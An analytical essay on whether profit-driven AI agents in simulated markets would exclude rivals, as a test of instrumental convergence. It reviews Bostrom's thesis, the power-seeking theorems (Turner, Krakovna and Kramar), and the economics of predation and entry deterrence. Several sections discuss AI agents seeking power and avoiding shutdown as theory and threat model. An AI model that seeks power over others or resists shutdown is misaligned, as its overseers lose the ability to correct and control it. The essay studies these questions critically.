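# Market power seeking by profit-driven agents as a test of instrumental convergence

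## Power as a means to an end, in general and in markets

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, because a few things, such as money, information, survival and influence over others, help with almost any goal. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss it mostly as a reason to worry about AI, because a capable AI system might seek power over people even if nobody gave it that goal. Economists have long studied a narrower case. A firm that drives its only competitor out of business so that it can raise its prices has sought power as a means to a known end, profit.

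Researchers can study instrumental convergence and market power together by putting software agents in charge of firms in a simulated market, having them pursue profit, and recording whether they get rid of their rivals. An agent that does so appears to show instrumental convergence, but whether it does depends on exactly how the claim is defined and on what it means for software to pursue profit.

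### Instrumental convergence

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve a final goal. For someone saving up to sail around the world, the voyage is the final goal and the money is an instrumental one.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies, including self-protection and acquiring resources, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated how even a narrow goal could lead to these drives by imagining a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to collect space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost every goal, and its goal gives it no reason to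 care who gets hurt. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) added that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors. It also included a point that applies directly to markets, that a system that gets resources early can keep others from using them.

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and standard wording. The thesis holds that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. An agent can pursue these without feeling an urge to. Bostrom points out that hardly anyone has a drive to file a tax return, but filing one averts trouble that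 would get in the way of most other things people want. He also made a qualification that is important for markets. Agents that compete with others of similar power may find that investing in more resources is not worthwhile, and he wrote that nobody yet fully understood the effects of such strategic considerations.

Bostrom's thesis moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates these two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the stronger claim that agents will pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

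Goal Realization does not imply Goal Pursuit. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Many people who do pursue money, for instance by working for a salary, find the idea of ruling the world unappealing. He concludes that the leading arguments, including a set of mathematical theorems about power-seeking, fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the version that the argument for existential risk depends on.

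A market experiment can provide evidence on Goal Pursuit, which is whether an agent that would profit from more power acquires it, at a cost, when it could also make money in other ways. It can add little on Goal Realization, since more control over its price will, other things equal, help a firm make money. It also can't provide much evidence about catastrophe.

### Market power

In these arguments, power is the ability to influence what happens. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) treats it as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes, and observes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. In his example, the members of a group ordering pizza are so deferential that they all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests, so each has complete power over the order. Agents compete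 for power when they want different things and won't give way, as is usually the case for two shops selling the same goods on the same street.

Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) without losing so many sales that the higher price becomes unprofitable. Nearly every seller has a little. *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 report on antitrust law that the US Department of Justice issued and withdrew the following year, gives the example of a dry cleaner whose customers will pay slightly more to avoid walking another block or two. Monopoly power is market power that is much greater and longer-lasting. The US Supreme Court defines it as "the power to control prices or exclude competition".

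The usual yardstick is the Lerner index, which the economist Abba Lerner set out in 1934:

L = (P − MC) / P

Here P is the price and MC the marginal cost. A firm with a price of 10 and a marginal cost of 6 has an index of (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4, and a firm in perfect competition, which sells at marginal cost, has an index of 0. When a firm sets its price to maximize current profit, the index equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage of its sales that the firm would lose by raising its price one per cent. An index of 0.4 therefore corresponds to an elasticity of 2.5. Customers who can switch to a rival will leave over a small price rise, so the elasticity is high. Without the rival, the elasticity falls, perhaps to 1.67, and the most profitable price for the same product rises to 15, which gives an index of 0.6.

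The Lerner index measures the use of market power but not the effort to gain it. A firm that sells a product for 5 when it costs 6 to make, in order to bankrupt a competitor, has an index of −0.2 just when it is seeking power hardest. An index of 0.6 also looks the same whether the firm has eliminated its competitors or colluded with them. Detecting power-seeking in a market therefore requires tracking what happens to rivals as well as prices.

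### Getting rid of rivals, and a reason to keep them

Exclusion is any conduct that removes, weakens or keeps out competitors. One form is predation, in which a firm gives up profit now to drive a rival out and earn more afterwards. Suppose a bakery makes a profit of 2,000 a month with another bakery across the road. It starts selling bread below cost and loses 1,000 a month instead, so the price war costs it 3,000 a month. After three months the other bakery closes, and the survivor has given up 9,000. If it can then make 3,500 a month, 1,500 more than before the war, it needs six months without a competitor to get its money back, which economists call recoupment. A new baker who moved into the empty premises after a few weeks would prevent this. The economist Simon Roberts (2021), in *Economic Analysis and Evidence in Abuse Cases*, a background note for the OECD, treats predatory pricing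 as the most obvious case of exclusion that costs the excluder something.

Foreclosure works by denying a rival something it needs: supplies, customers or access to a platform. In Roberts's example, a dominant drinks maker lends corner shops a refrigerator on condition that they put no other brand in it. Competitors' drinks are then sold warm, even if the dominant firm hasn't cut its prices. A firm that owns an ingredient its competitors must buy may also refuse to sell it, or charge so much that they can't make a profit at the going retail price (a "margin squeeze"). Refusing to sell only hurts competitors if they have no good alternative supplier.

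An incumbent can try to deter rivals before they enter the market. The owner of a small town's only cinema, for example, might build a second screen before the town needs it, to show anyone thinking of opening another cinema how hard it would be to fill the seats. An incumbent's high prices may not attract newcomers because, as Roberts explains, a newcomer's profits depend on the price after it opens. The incumbent therefore has a reason to look like a low-cost firm that could win a price war.

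Firms can also collude to keep prices high, but this requires at least one rival to survive. British Airways and Virgin Atlantic colluded on ticket surcharges between 2004 and 2006, raising them from £5 to £60, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Firms can collude and exclude rivals at the same time. Roberts notes that two or three firms with a tacit understanding may each act to shut out smaller competitors. Still, a profit-seeking agent that finds collusion first may have little use for exclusion.

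### What it means for software to maximize profit

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical signal. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. In a simulated market, the state might be everyone's latest prices, the action a new price, and the reward the month's profit. "Maximize profit" then means only that the experimenter uses profit as the reward. The discount factor matters a lot for exclusion. A profit of 100 ten steps ahead counts as about 60 at γ = 0.95 but only about 0.1 at γ = 0.5, so at the lower value the agent has hardly any reason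 to sacrifice anything for a monopoly that far off.

An agent rewarded for profit may learn to pursue something else. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected the keys and ignored the chests. A pricing agent could make a similar mistake. If its best months in training always came just after a rival left the market, it might keep driving rivals out even in markets where doing so loses money. Its behavior would then be poor evidence about instrumental goals, because it would be treating exclusion as something like a final goal.

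A language-model agent is built around a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Tarsney doesn't consider such models particularly agentic on their own, but developers can embed one in a larger program. The user writes an objective in ordinary words, such as "maximize profit", and the model draws up a plan. The program carries out the plan with the tools it has, then returns the results to the model to use in the next round. Some programs also give the model a memory so that it can act over many steps.

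What the model has learned in training about business, law and decent behaviour can counteract that sentence. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. The model said it would not, and gave moral reasons. An answer in a chat is weak evidence about what a model would do over months of running a business, but this one suggests that telling a language model to pursue one goal may not produce an agent with only one goal.

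### Why look in a market

Even so, a simulated market has advantages that are hard to get elsewhere. When a real firm cuts its price and outlives its competitor, its accounts may not show whether it was predatory or merely efficient. Marginal costs are difficult to measure, as the Richmond Fed (one of the US central bank's regional banks) notes, and nobody can observe the price that perfect competition would have produced. Accounting figures also seldom reflect a firm's true economic costs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In a simulation, the experimenter sets both the costs and the goal. A rival's exit can be dated exactly, and the sacrifice and the later gain are both measured in money, the same unit as the goal.

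However, instrumental convergence predicts rather little about a market of evenly matched firms. Bostrom's qualification about competitors of similar power applies directly to such a market. Tarsney likewise thinks that the convergence of power may tell us relatively little about agents in a world with many powerful players, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other attractive options. He expects it to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. So a simulated market in which no firm excluded another would be only weak evidence against the theory.

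These experiments raise three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether agents can discover exclusion in a market where it is profitable, which researchers can answer from a log of prices and exits. The second is whether agents choose exclusion for the power it brings. Answering this requires tests of motive, because a firm with low costs may drive out a competitor just by charging a low price, one it would have charged even if the competitor had been certain to survive. The third is whether agents with other goals would do the same. Instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals, and an experiment in which every agent pursues profit tests only one.

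## What the power-seeking theorems predict, and how far a market fits them

Bostrom's thesis is about "a wide range of final goals", but he gave no way of counting goals. Several computer scientists have since proved theorems about how many of all possible goals make it best for an agent to gain power, where a goal is any way of assigning rewards to the situations the agent could end up in. A firm in a simulated market meets some of the theorems' conditions but not others.

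### A formula for power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. The model has the states, actions, rewards and discount factor γ already described. It has a finite number of states, and the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

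A reward function R lists how much each state is worth to the agent. Once R is fixed, every state s has an optimal value V(s, γ), the total discounted reward that the agent collects if it starts in s and makes the best possible choices from then on. A state with a high optimal value is a good place to be for an agent with that goal. Turner and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on any one goal, so they took an average over many:

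POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step. Otherwise, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A state the agent can never leave, such as shutdown, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its current state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. POWER measures how well placed the agent is to get what it wants, whatever that is.

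### The two results

The first result is that states with more options have more POWER. A state s has more options than a state s′ if, after some relabelling of states, the agent could do from s everything worth doing from s′, and something else.

There are always goals for which this fails. If an agent values only shutdown, the shutdown state gives it as much POWER as possible. The result therefore holds for "most" goals, in a sense that depends on permuting a distribution D so that the same rewards go to different states. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any D, at least as many of the permuted versions give s more POWER than s′ as give s′ more than s. The proof pairs each version that favours s′ with a different version that favours s, obtained by swapping the rewards of the matching states.

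The second result compares two actions. Suppose the first leads to a region of states containing a relabelled copy of the region the second leads to, and the agent can reach these regions only through this choice. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many permutations of the rewards as the second. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. When only long-run average reward matters, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

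### A toy market

Suppose a bakery must make a permanent choice between driving out the bakery across the road and leaving it alone. If it drives out its rival, it can settle into one of three lasting arrangements: charging more for the same bread, taking over the empty premises, or opening only in the mornings. If it leaves its rival alone, the two lasting arrangements are continuing to sell the same bread as its rival and switching to cakes. Each of the five arrangements gets a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

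Each of the five arrangements is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies behind exclusion with probability 3/5. Counting permutations gives the same answer, since 72 of the 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the five arrangements put the highest reward behind exclusion.

The expected rewards also favour exclusion. The chance that n draws all fall below x is xⁿ, so the highest draw averages n/(n + 1), which is 3/4 after exclusion (n = 3) and 2/3 after accommodation (n = 2). These averages are also the POWER of the two positions, because from either one the bakery can go straight to its favourite arrangement and stay there. Excluding the rival is therefore power-seeking, and it is also the best choice more often than not, even though the calculation does not involve money.

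The answer depends heavily on the choice being final. A bakery that accommodates its rival this year could usually still start a price war next year, in which case accommodation would leave all five arrangements within reach. The best of them would have an expected value of 5/6 if the bakery is patient enough to ignore the delay. Keeping options open would then mean accommodating the rival.

More POWER doesn't guarantee that an action is optimal more often, either. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, the same figures as in the toy market, but the action with more POWER is optimal only a third of the time. A bakery would be in this position if exclusion led to one new arrangement and the bakery could still reach the two shared ones by letting a new baker in later. Exclusion would then only delay the bakery whenever a shared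 arrangement was best.

### Profit is one goal

Suppose the reward is monthly profit. If the bakery excludes its rival, it can make 3,500 by raising prices, 3,000 by running two shops or 1,500 by opening only in the mornings. If it accommodates the rival, it can make 2,000 selling bread or 2,600 selling cakes. Exclusion is best, ignoring the cost of the price war. If cakes brought in 3,700, accommodation would be best even though exclusion would still offer three arrangements against two, and adding a hundred unprofitable arrangements to exclusion would not change that.

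The theorem still holds here, since 72 of the 120 permutations of these five figures favour exclusion. But only one of the 120 represents profit. Another would reward the bakery with 3,500 for opening only in the mornings and 1,500 for raising its prices as a monopolist, which would give the agent a goal other than profit. An experiment with profit-driven agents therefore tests only one permutation, and whether that one favours exclusion depends entirely on the profit figures. If the experimenter has chosen figures that make exclusion profitable, and the agent excludes its rival, this shows that the agent can find a profitable strategy, but not that most goals favour exclusion.

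A closer test of the theorem would keep the market the same and vary the goal, as some experimenters have done with language models. One agent might try to sell as many loaves as possible, another to employ as many people as possible, and another to keep bread cheap. These goals still wouldn't be a fair sample of permutations, because people don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that weighting every permutation equally is an assumption, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

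Rivals are another problem because the model's rule for moving between states is fixed. It can describe a market in which the other firm follows a fixed pricing strategy, but not one in which the other firm is also learning. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents, which is the subject of a market experiment on exclusion.

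### Agents that learn

The original theorems cover only agents that choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that a weaker property, retargetability, is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. A decision-making process is retargetable if changing its settings, typically the reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

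A simplified Pac-Man game has three possible endings: death by ghost, a cherry and an apple. The agent values them at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The ghost ranks highest in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit ranks highest in the other four. More generally, if every setting that leads away from power corresponds to n separate settings that lead towards it, then at least n times as many settings lead towards power as away from it. In this game, n is 2. The result covers perfect maximizers, some agents that learn by trial and error, and even an agent that picks its ending at random. It doesn't cover an agent that heads for the ghost whatever its settings.

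An agent must also be competent enough to reach the relevant outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an early deep-learning method, doesn't explore well enough to learn to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can send it elsewhere. Suppose the first room has only a key, and a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. The agent stays if the key is worth more and leaves if the experimenter swaps the two values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to seek power.

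A pricing program that never keeps its prices low long enough to bankrupt a rival is like DQN in the first room. Its failure to exclude rivals is poor evidence about what a better learner would do. A market experiment can test part of Turner and Tadepalli's speculation by checking whether stronger algorithms more often learn to exclude rivals when doing so is profitable.

Training also shapes an agent's goals, so the permutations are probably not all equally relevant. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly address this by considering only the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best available. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both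 compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Training didn't reveal anything about the rewards there, so permuting them produces goals that fit the training equally well. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly produces a goal that favours staying on, because the agent can now collect the former shutdown reward many times instead of once. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent when n is nine.

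This is only a partial answer, because Krakovna and Kramar still assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Their other assumptions fit markets badly. They require that no reward is negative, but a bakery that can only make losses has a good reason to close. They also assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training, which is false if a pricing agent is trained and tested in the same market. And the theorem is about the agent's own survival, so even if a market met every assumption, the theorem wouldn't directly predict whether the agent would try to put a rival out of business.

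### Two agents in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) extended the POWER formula to two agents and computed it in small simulated worlds. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI system. H first learns the best policy for each of many random reward functions in a world without a trained opponent. The experimenters then freeze H's policies, and A learns the best response to each one for its own random reward functions. An agent's POWER in a state is the value it can expect there, averaged over all these pairs of reward functions.

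One of these worlds is a maze with 31 cells. Each of the two agents can be in any cell, so there are 961 states. The agents' goals are statistically independent, but positions that were good for one still tended to be bad for the other. In one comparison of short-sighted agents, H had a POWER of 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction, where A could move in more directions.

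Harris and simonsdsuo summarized such conflicts by correlating the two agents' POWER across all states. They also tried a version in which the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, so that one could block the other's path.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, since both did better by keeping out of each other's way, but it made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. A then had the most POWER when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was close enough to trap it there. Harris and simonsdsuo saw no sign of this at discount factors below about 0.9, but it appeared fairly abruptly above that.

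Trapping a competitor in a corridor is a lot like foreclosure, and the maze experiments cover a wide range of goals, which profit experiments don't. But H can't adapt to A, which makes it unusually easy to exploit, like a shop that never changes its prices whatever its competitor does. The rewards also depend on both agents' positions, so each has a stake in where the other goes. Firms in a market have such a stake in each other's behavior, but agents in general may not. POWER also measures how useful a position would be on average, not how often A would actually trap H. Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation.

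### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs but argues that they support the wrong premise. If an AI system were already trying to disempower humanity, a tendency to avoid shutdown would make it harder to stop, but that tendency doesn't show that it would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others, and power in their sense is compatible with wanting to save the whales. Similarly, a bakery can gain options by buying a second oven without directly harming its competitor. The maze results partly answer Thorstad, because they show that one agent's gain in options can reduce another's even when their goals are unrelated. How often this happens depends on the environment.

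Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges the reliance on counting states. It replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep in different ways and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the second result implies that most permutations favour going there, so adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to make AI systems harmless. One could object that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this gives up the reasoning that made shutdown look unlikely, which also relied on counting states.

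The toy market has the same weakness. If we split "switch to cakes" into separate arrangements for cakes, pies and biscuits, there are four ways to accommodate the rival, and the probability that exclusion is best drops from 3/5 to 3/7, even though the bakery's situation hasn't changed. Requiring similar arrangements to get similar rewards seems right, but it makes the prediction depend on knowing what the agent cares about.

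Thorstad also doubts that permuted goals reveal much about real agents. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem helps with this objection only where training leaves the agent's goal open. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would instil different goals, but they label this speculation.

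Tarsney is more sympathetic, and examines how much of the idea holds with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings. He considers agents that maximize expected utility, with randomly generated preferences over final outcomes. Such an agent is practically certain to choose one position over another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does and extends the range in every direction. Having more money comes close to meeting this condition, but excluding a rival doesn't, because it rules out outcomes that require the rival, such as collusion.

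Many pairs of positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are five outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other four with a probability of 1/4 each. The other lets it raise the probability of any one to 3/7, leaving the rest at 1/7 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the others prefers the first position, because it can avoid the bad outcome for certain. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest prefers the second, where its chance of success is 3/7 instead of 1/4. Tarsney proves that, because of cases like this, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. A price war can pose the same kind of choice. It may raise the chances of both monopoly and bankruptcy, which would suit a firm desperate for a monopoly but not one that mainly wants to survive.

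The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also studied agents with random desires. He found a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later, as the theorems would suggest, but also a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. When critics objected that agents with random desires would want more control, Gallow replied that such agents are somewhat biased towards power-seeking plans because there are more of these plans, but also somewhat biased against them because the plans are less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow's work, notes that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer others to interact with.

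Both biases would apply to a bakery with unknown goals that was considering a price war, since winning could give it new options but the rival might not give in. If the bakery's goal is profit, there is no need to guess which bias is stronger, because whether the price war is worthwhile depends on how much it costs, how likely the rival is to close, and how long it takes for another bakery to open.

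## When excluding rivals pays: results from economic theory

For several decades, many economists thought that a price war to drive out a rival would almost never be worth its cost. Later models showed that such a price war can be profitable, but only in markets with particular features. In many markets, a purely profit-driven agent does best by not trying to exclude its rivals.

### The case against predation

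McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, argued that there was neither sound logic nor good documentation behind the legend that Standard Oil took over American oil refining in the late nineteenth century by cutting its prices in one market at a time until its competitors there failed. Aaron Director of the University of Chicago Law School had predicted, without looking at the facts, that Standard never systematically used this technique. The prediction astounded McGee, who went through the trial record to check it.

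His argument begins with the predator's losses in a price war. A firm can push the market price down only by serving the customers it lures away, so it has to sell more at a loss. If it has 75 per cent of the market and the same costs as its competitors, it loses about three times as much as all of them together. Competitors can increase its losses by closing temporarily, leaving the predator to serve everyone, and reopening when prices rise. Even bankruptcy may not remove the competition for good, because somebody else can buy the plant and restart it.

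McGee thought that a firm wanting a monopoly would do better to buy its rivals than to start a price war. The bakery in the earlier example gave up 9,000 in a three-month price war. It could instead offer that 9,000 to the baker across the road on the first day and start charging monopoly prices three months sooner. The other baker should accept if he expected to lose the war, and might refuse if he expected to outlast it, but in that case starting the war would be a bad idea anyway. McGee added that no method of monopolizing a market makes sense if new firms can enter quickly and easily.

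These arguments had a legal purpose. *The Chicago School and the Irrelevance of Predation* (Giocoli, 2022) explains that Chicago scholars had to discredit the traditional story of predation as part of their wider attack on the case law about monopolization. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, but they have gaps. A firm can buy its rivals only where the law allows it, as McGee acknowledged. A bakery that pays competitors to leave may also attract people who open bakeries just to collect the payment. And McGee's comparison treats each price war in isolation, but a firm with branches in many towns might accept a loss in one to frighten off competitors in the others.

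### The chain-store paradox

Reinhard Selten examined this possibility in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a potential competitor decides whether to open a shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1 by using its money elsewhere. If the competitor opens a shop, the chain can share the market, which gives them 2 each, or fight, which gives them both 0.

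Fighting early looks sensible. In an example from *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986), the chain fights the first seven competitors and the next nine stay out. The chain earns 45 from those nine towns, already more than the 40 it would earn by sharing all 20.

But in the twentieth and last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so if a competitor opens there, the chain will share and take 2 instead of 0. The competitor knows this and opens. In the nineteenth town, fighting can't affect what happens in the twentieth, so the chain shares again, and the competitor there opens too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier town back to the first, so every competitor opens and the chain never fights.

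In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The chain-store game has other equilibria, including one in which nobody opens because the chain threatens to fight everybody, though it would not want to carry out that threat if someone did open. Game theorists usually rule out such threats by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every strategy is still a best response from any point in the game, including points the players never reach. Sharing everywhere is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

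Selten didn't expect well-informed people to behave this way, and thought that explaining their behavior would require a theory of limited rationality. He also warned against taking the story as a model of a real situation. Still, the result complicates any simple link between intelligence and power. The chain would earn 100 if no competitors entered and 40 if they all did, so power over entry would be valuable, but it can't get that power because everyone knows it is rational. A cruder chain that always fought, and that everyone expected to fight, would earn 100.

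### Paying in advance for a fight

One remedy is for the incumbent to change its own incentives before anyone enters. Suppose that in a single market the incumbent earns 10 alone, 4 if it shares the market with an entrant, and 1 if it fights. The entrant makes money if the incumbent shares and loses money if it fights. Since 4 is more than 1, the incumbent will share, so the entrant comes in.

Now suppose the incumbent prepares for a fight by spending C on something useful only in a fight, such as an oven big enough to flood the street with cheap bread. If there is a fight, the oven pays for itself and the incumbent still gets 1. Otherwise C is wasted, and the incumbent gets 4 − C if it shares the market or 10 − C if it has the market to itself.

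Fighting becomes credible if 1 > 4 − C, so C must be more than 3. Preparing is worthwhile if 10 − C > 4, so C must be less than 6. Exclusion therefore works only if C is between 3 and 6.

| Cost of preparing (C) | Prepared incumbent's profit from sharing or fighting | Entrant's choice after seeing the preparation | Incumbent's profit if it prepares | Incumbent's profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
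| 2 | 2 or 1 | Enters | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | −1 or 1 | Stays out | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | −3 or 1 | Stays out | 3 | 4 |

Preparation can be too cheap to deter entry. The oven deters the entrant because it makes sharing the market worse for the incumbent, and if it costs only 2, the incumbent still prefers sharing to fighting. The incumbent also has to buy the oven before the entrant decides, the entrant has to see it, and the purchase has to be non-refundable.

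*Game Theory and Industrial Organization* (Bagwell and Wolinsky, 2002) describes how economists gradually worked out this logic. Earlier writers supposed that an incumbent could deter entry by charging a low price, even though a newcomer's profits depend on the price after it enters. In Michael Spence's 1977 model, the incumbent instead uses productive capacity, which is much harder to reverse than a price. It builds a large plant and threatens to run it at full output if anyone enters.

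The threat still wasn't always credible, because after entry the incumbent might prefer to leave part of the plant idle. Avinash Dixit's 1980 model addressed this by counting only the output that the incumbent would choose in the post-entry equilibrium. Spare capacity can still deter entry, because an incumbent that has already paid for its plant can produce more at a lower extra cost. Dixit noted in the 1979 working-paper version, *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, that the incumbent will try to exploit its influence over the entrant's expectations.

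Small changes to the model can reverse the result. Bagwell and Ramey (1996), in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, add fixed costs that a firm can avoid by shutting down. The entrant can then build such a large plant that the incumbent leaves. To prevent this, the incumbent usually has to build less capacity than it otherwise would. Allen, Kovenock and colleagues (1995), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, have the firms choose capacity in turn and then compete on price. They find that outcomes vary widely with the costs of setting up, building capacity and producing. So an experimenter can't assume that a firm gains power by building more capacity, even in a market where capacity is a sunk cost.

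### Low prices as a signal

Prices can deter entry if outsiders don't know the incumbent's costs. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed this in a 1982 model of limit pricing, the practice of charging less than the usual monopoly price to keep others out.

Suppose a bakery sells 10 − p loaves at a price of p. Each loaf costs either 4 or 2 to make, and only the bakery knows which. Without the threat of entry, a high-cost bakery would charge 7 and earn 9, and a low-cost bakery would charge 6 and earn 16. A newcomer would make money against a high-cost bakery but lose money against a low-cost one. Entry would reduce a high-cost bakery's later profit by 4 and a low-cost bakery's by 6.

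A high-cost bakery wants the newcomer to believe its costs are low. Charging 6 would reduce its profit from 9 to 8, a loss of 1 now to avoid losing 4 later, so the newcomer can't infer low costs from a price of 6. Charging 5 would reduce its profit to 5, and that loss of 4 would cancel the benefit. A low-cost bakery loses only 1 by charging 5, since its profit falls from 16 to 15. In one equilibrium, a low-cost bakery therefore charges 5 and keeps the newcomer out, while a high-cost bakery charges 7 and the newcomer enters. The threat of entry lowers the low-cost bakery's price, but the newcomer enters in the same cases as it would if it had known the costs from the start.

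If the newcomer already thinks the bakery is likely enough to have low costs, there is another kind of equilibrium, in which high-cost and low-cost bakeries charge the same price, perhaps 6. The newcomer learns nothing from the price and stays out. A high-cost bakery has then kept out a competitor that would have entered if it had known the bakery's costs. A low price therefore isn't enough to show that a firm has excluded anyone, even if the firm chose it because of the threat of entry.

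As Bagwell and Wolinsky explain, the same reasoning applies to a competitor deciding whether to stay in the market. A low price may convince it that the other firm has low costs and that its own prospects are poor. But if all firms know each other's costs, predation disappears from this model, because the competitor learns nothing about next year from a price cut this month. A programmer who gives every agent a full list of costs removes this reason to exclude rivals, perhaps unintentionally.

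### A reputation for fighting

Selten's backward induction works only if everyone is certain that the chain will share in the last town, certain that everyone else is certain, and so on. In 1981 Rosenthal argued that players should instead assign a probability to every later choice. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt among rivals can be enough for the chain to deter entry.

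In their version, the competitors think there is a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it gains from fighting. If an ordinary chain shares even once, competitors learn that it isn't strong, and every later one opens. If it fights, they remain unsure. With Selten's payoffs, fighting lowers the chain's payoff by 2 in the current town, but each later competitor that stays out raises it by 3.

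A competitor gains 1 by opening if the chain shares and loses 1 if the chain fights, so it opens only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most a half. If a fight follows anyway, the next competitor's estimate of the probability that the chain is strong must at least double. A probability of one in a thousand can double only nine times without exceeding 1, which limits how many competitors will risk opening. With n towns left, a competitor stays out if the probability that the chain is strong is more than (1/2)ⁿ. Since (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong is enough to keep competitors out while more than ten towns remain.

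The chain must also value future profits enough. Even in a very long game, it can gain at most 3γ/(1 − γ) from deterring all later competitors, where γ is the discount factor. This exceeds the immediate cost of 2 only if γ is above 0.4. Kreps and Wilson show that below this level, an ordinary chain shares the market the first time a competitor opens. If the competitor may also be a type that fights to the end, both firms may lose money for a long time, each hoping that the other will give in first.

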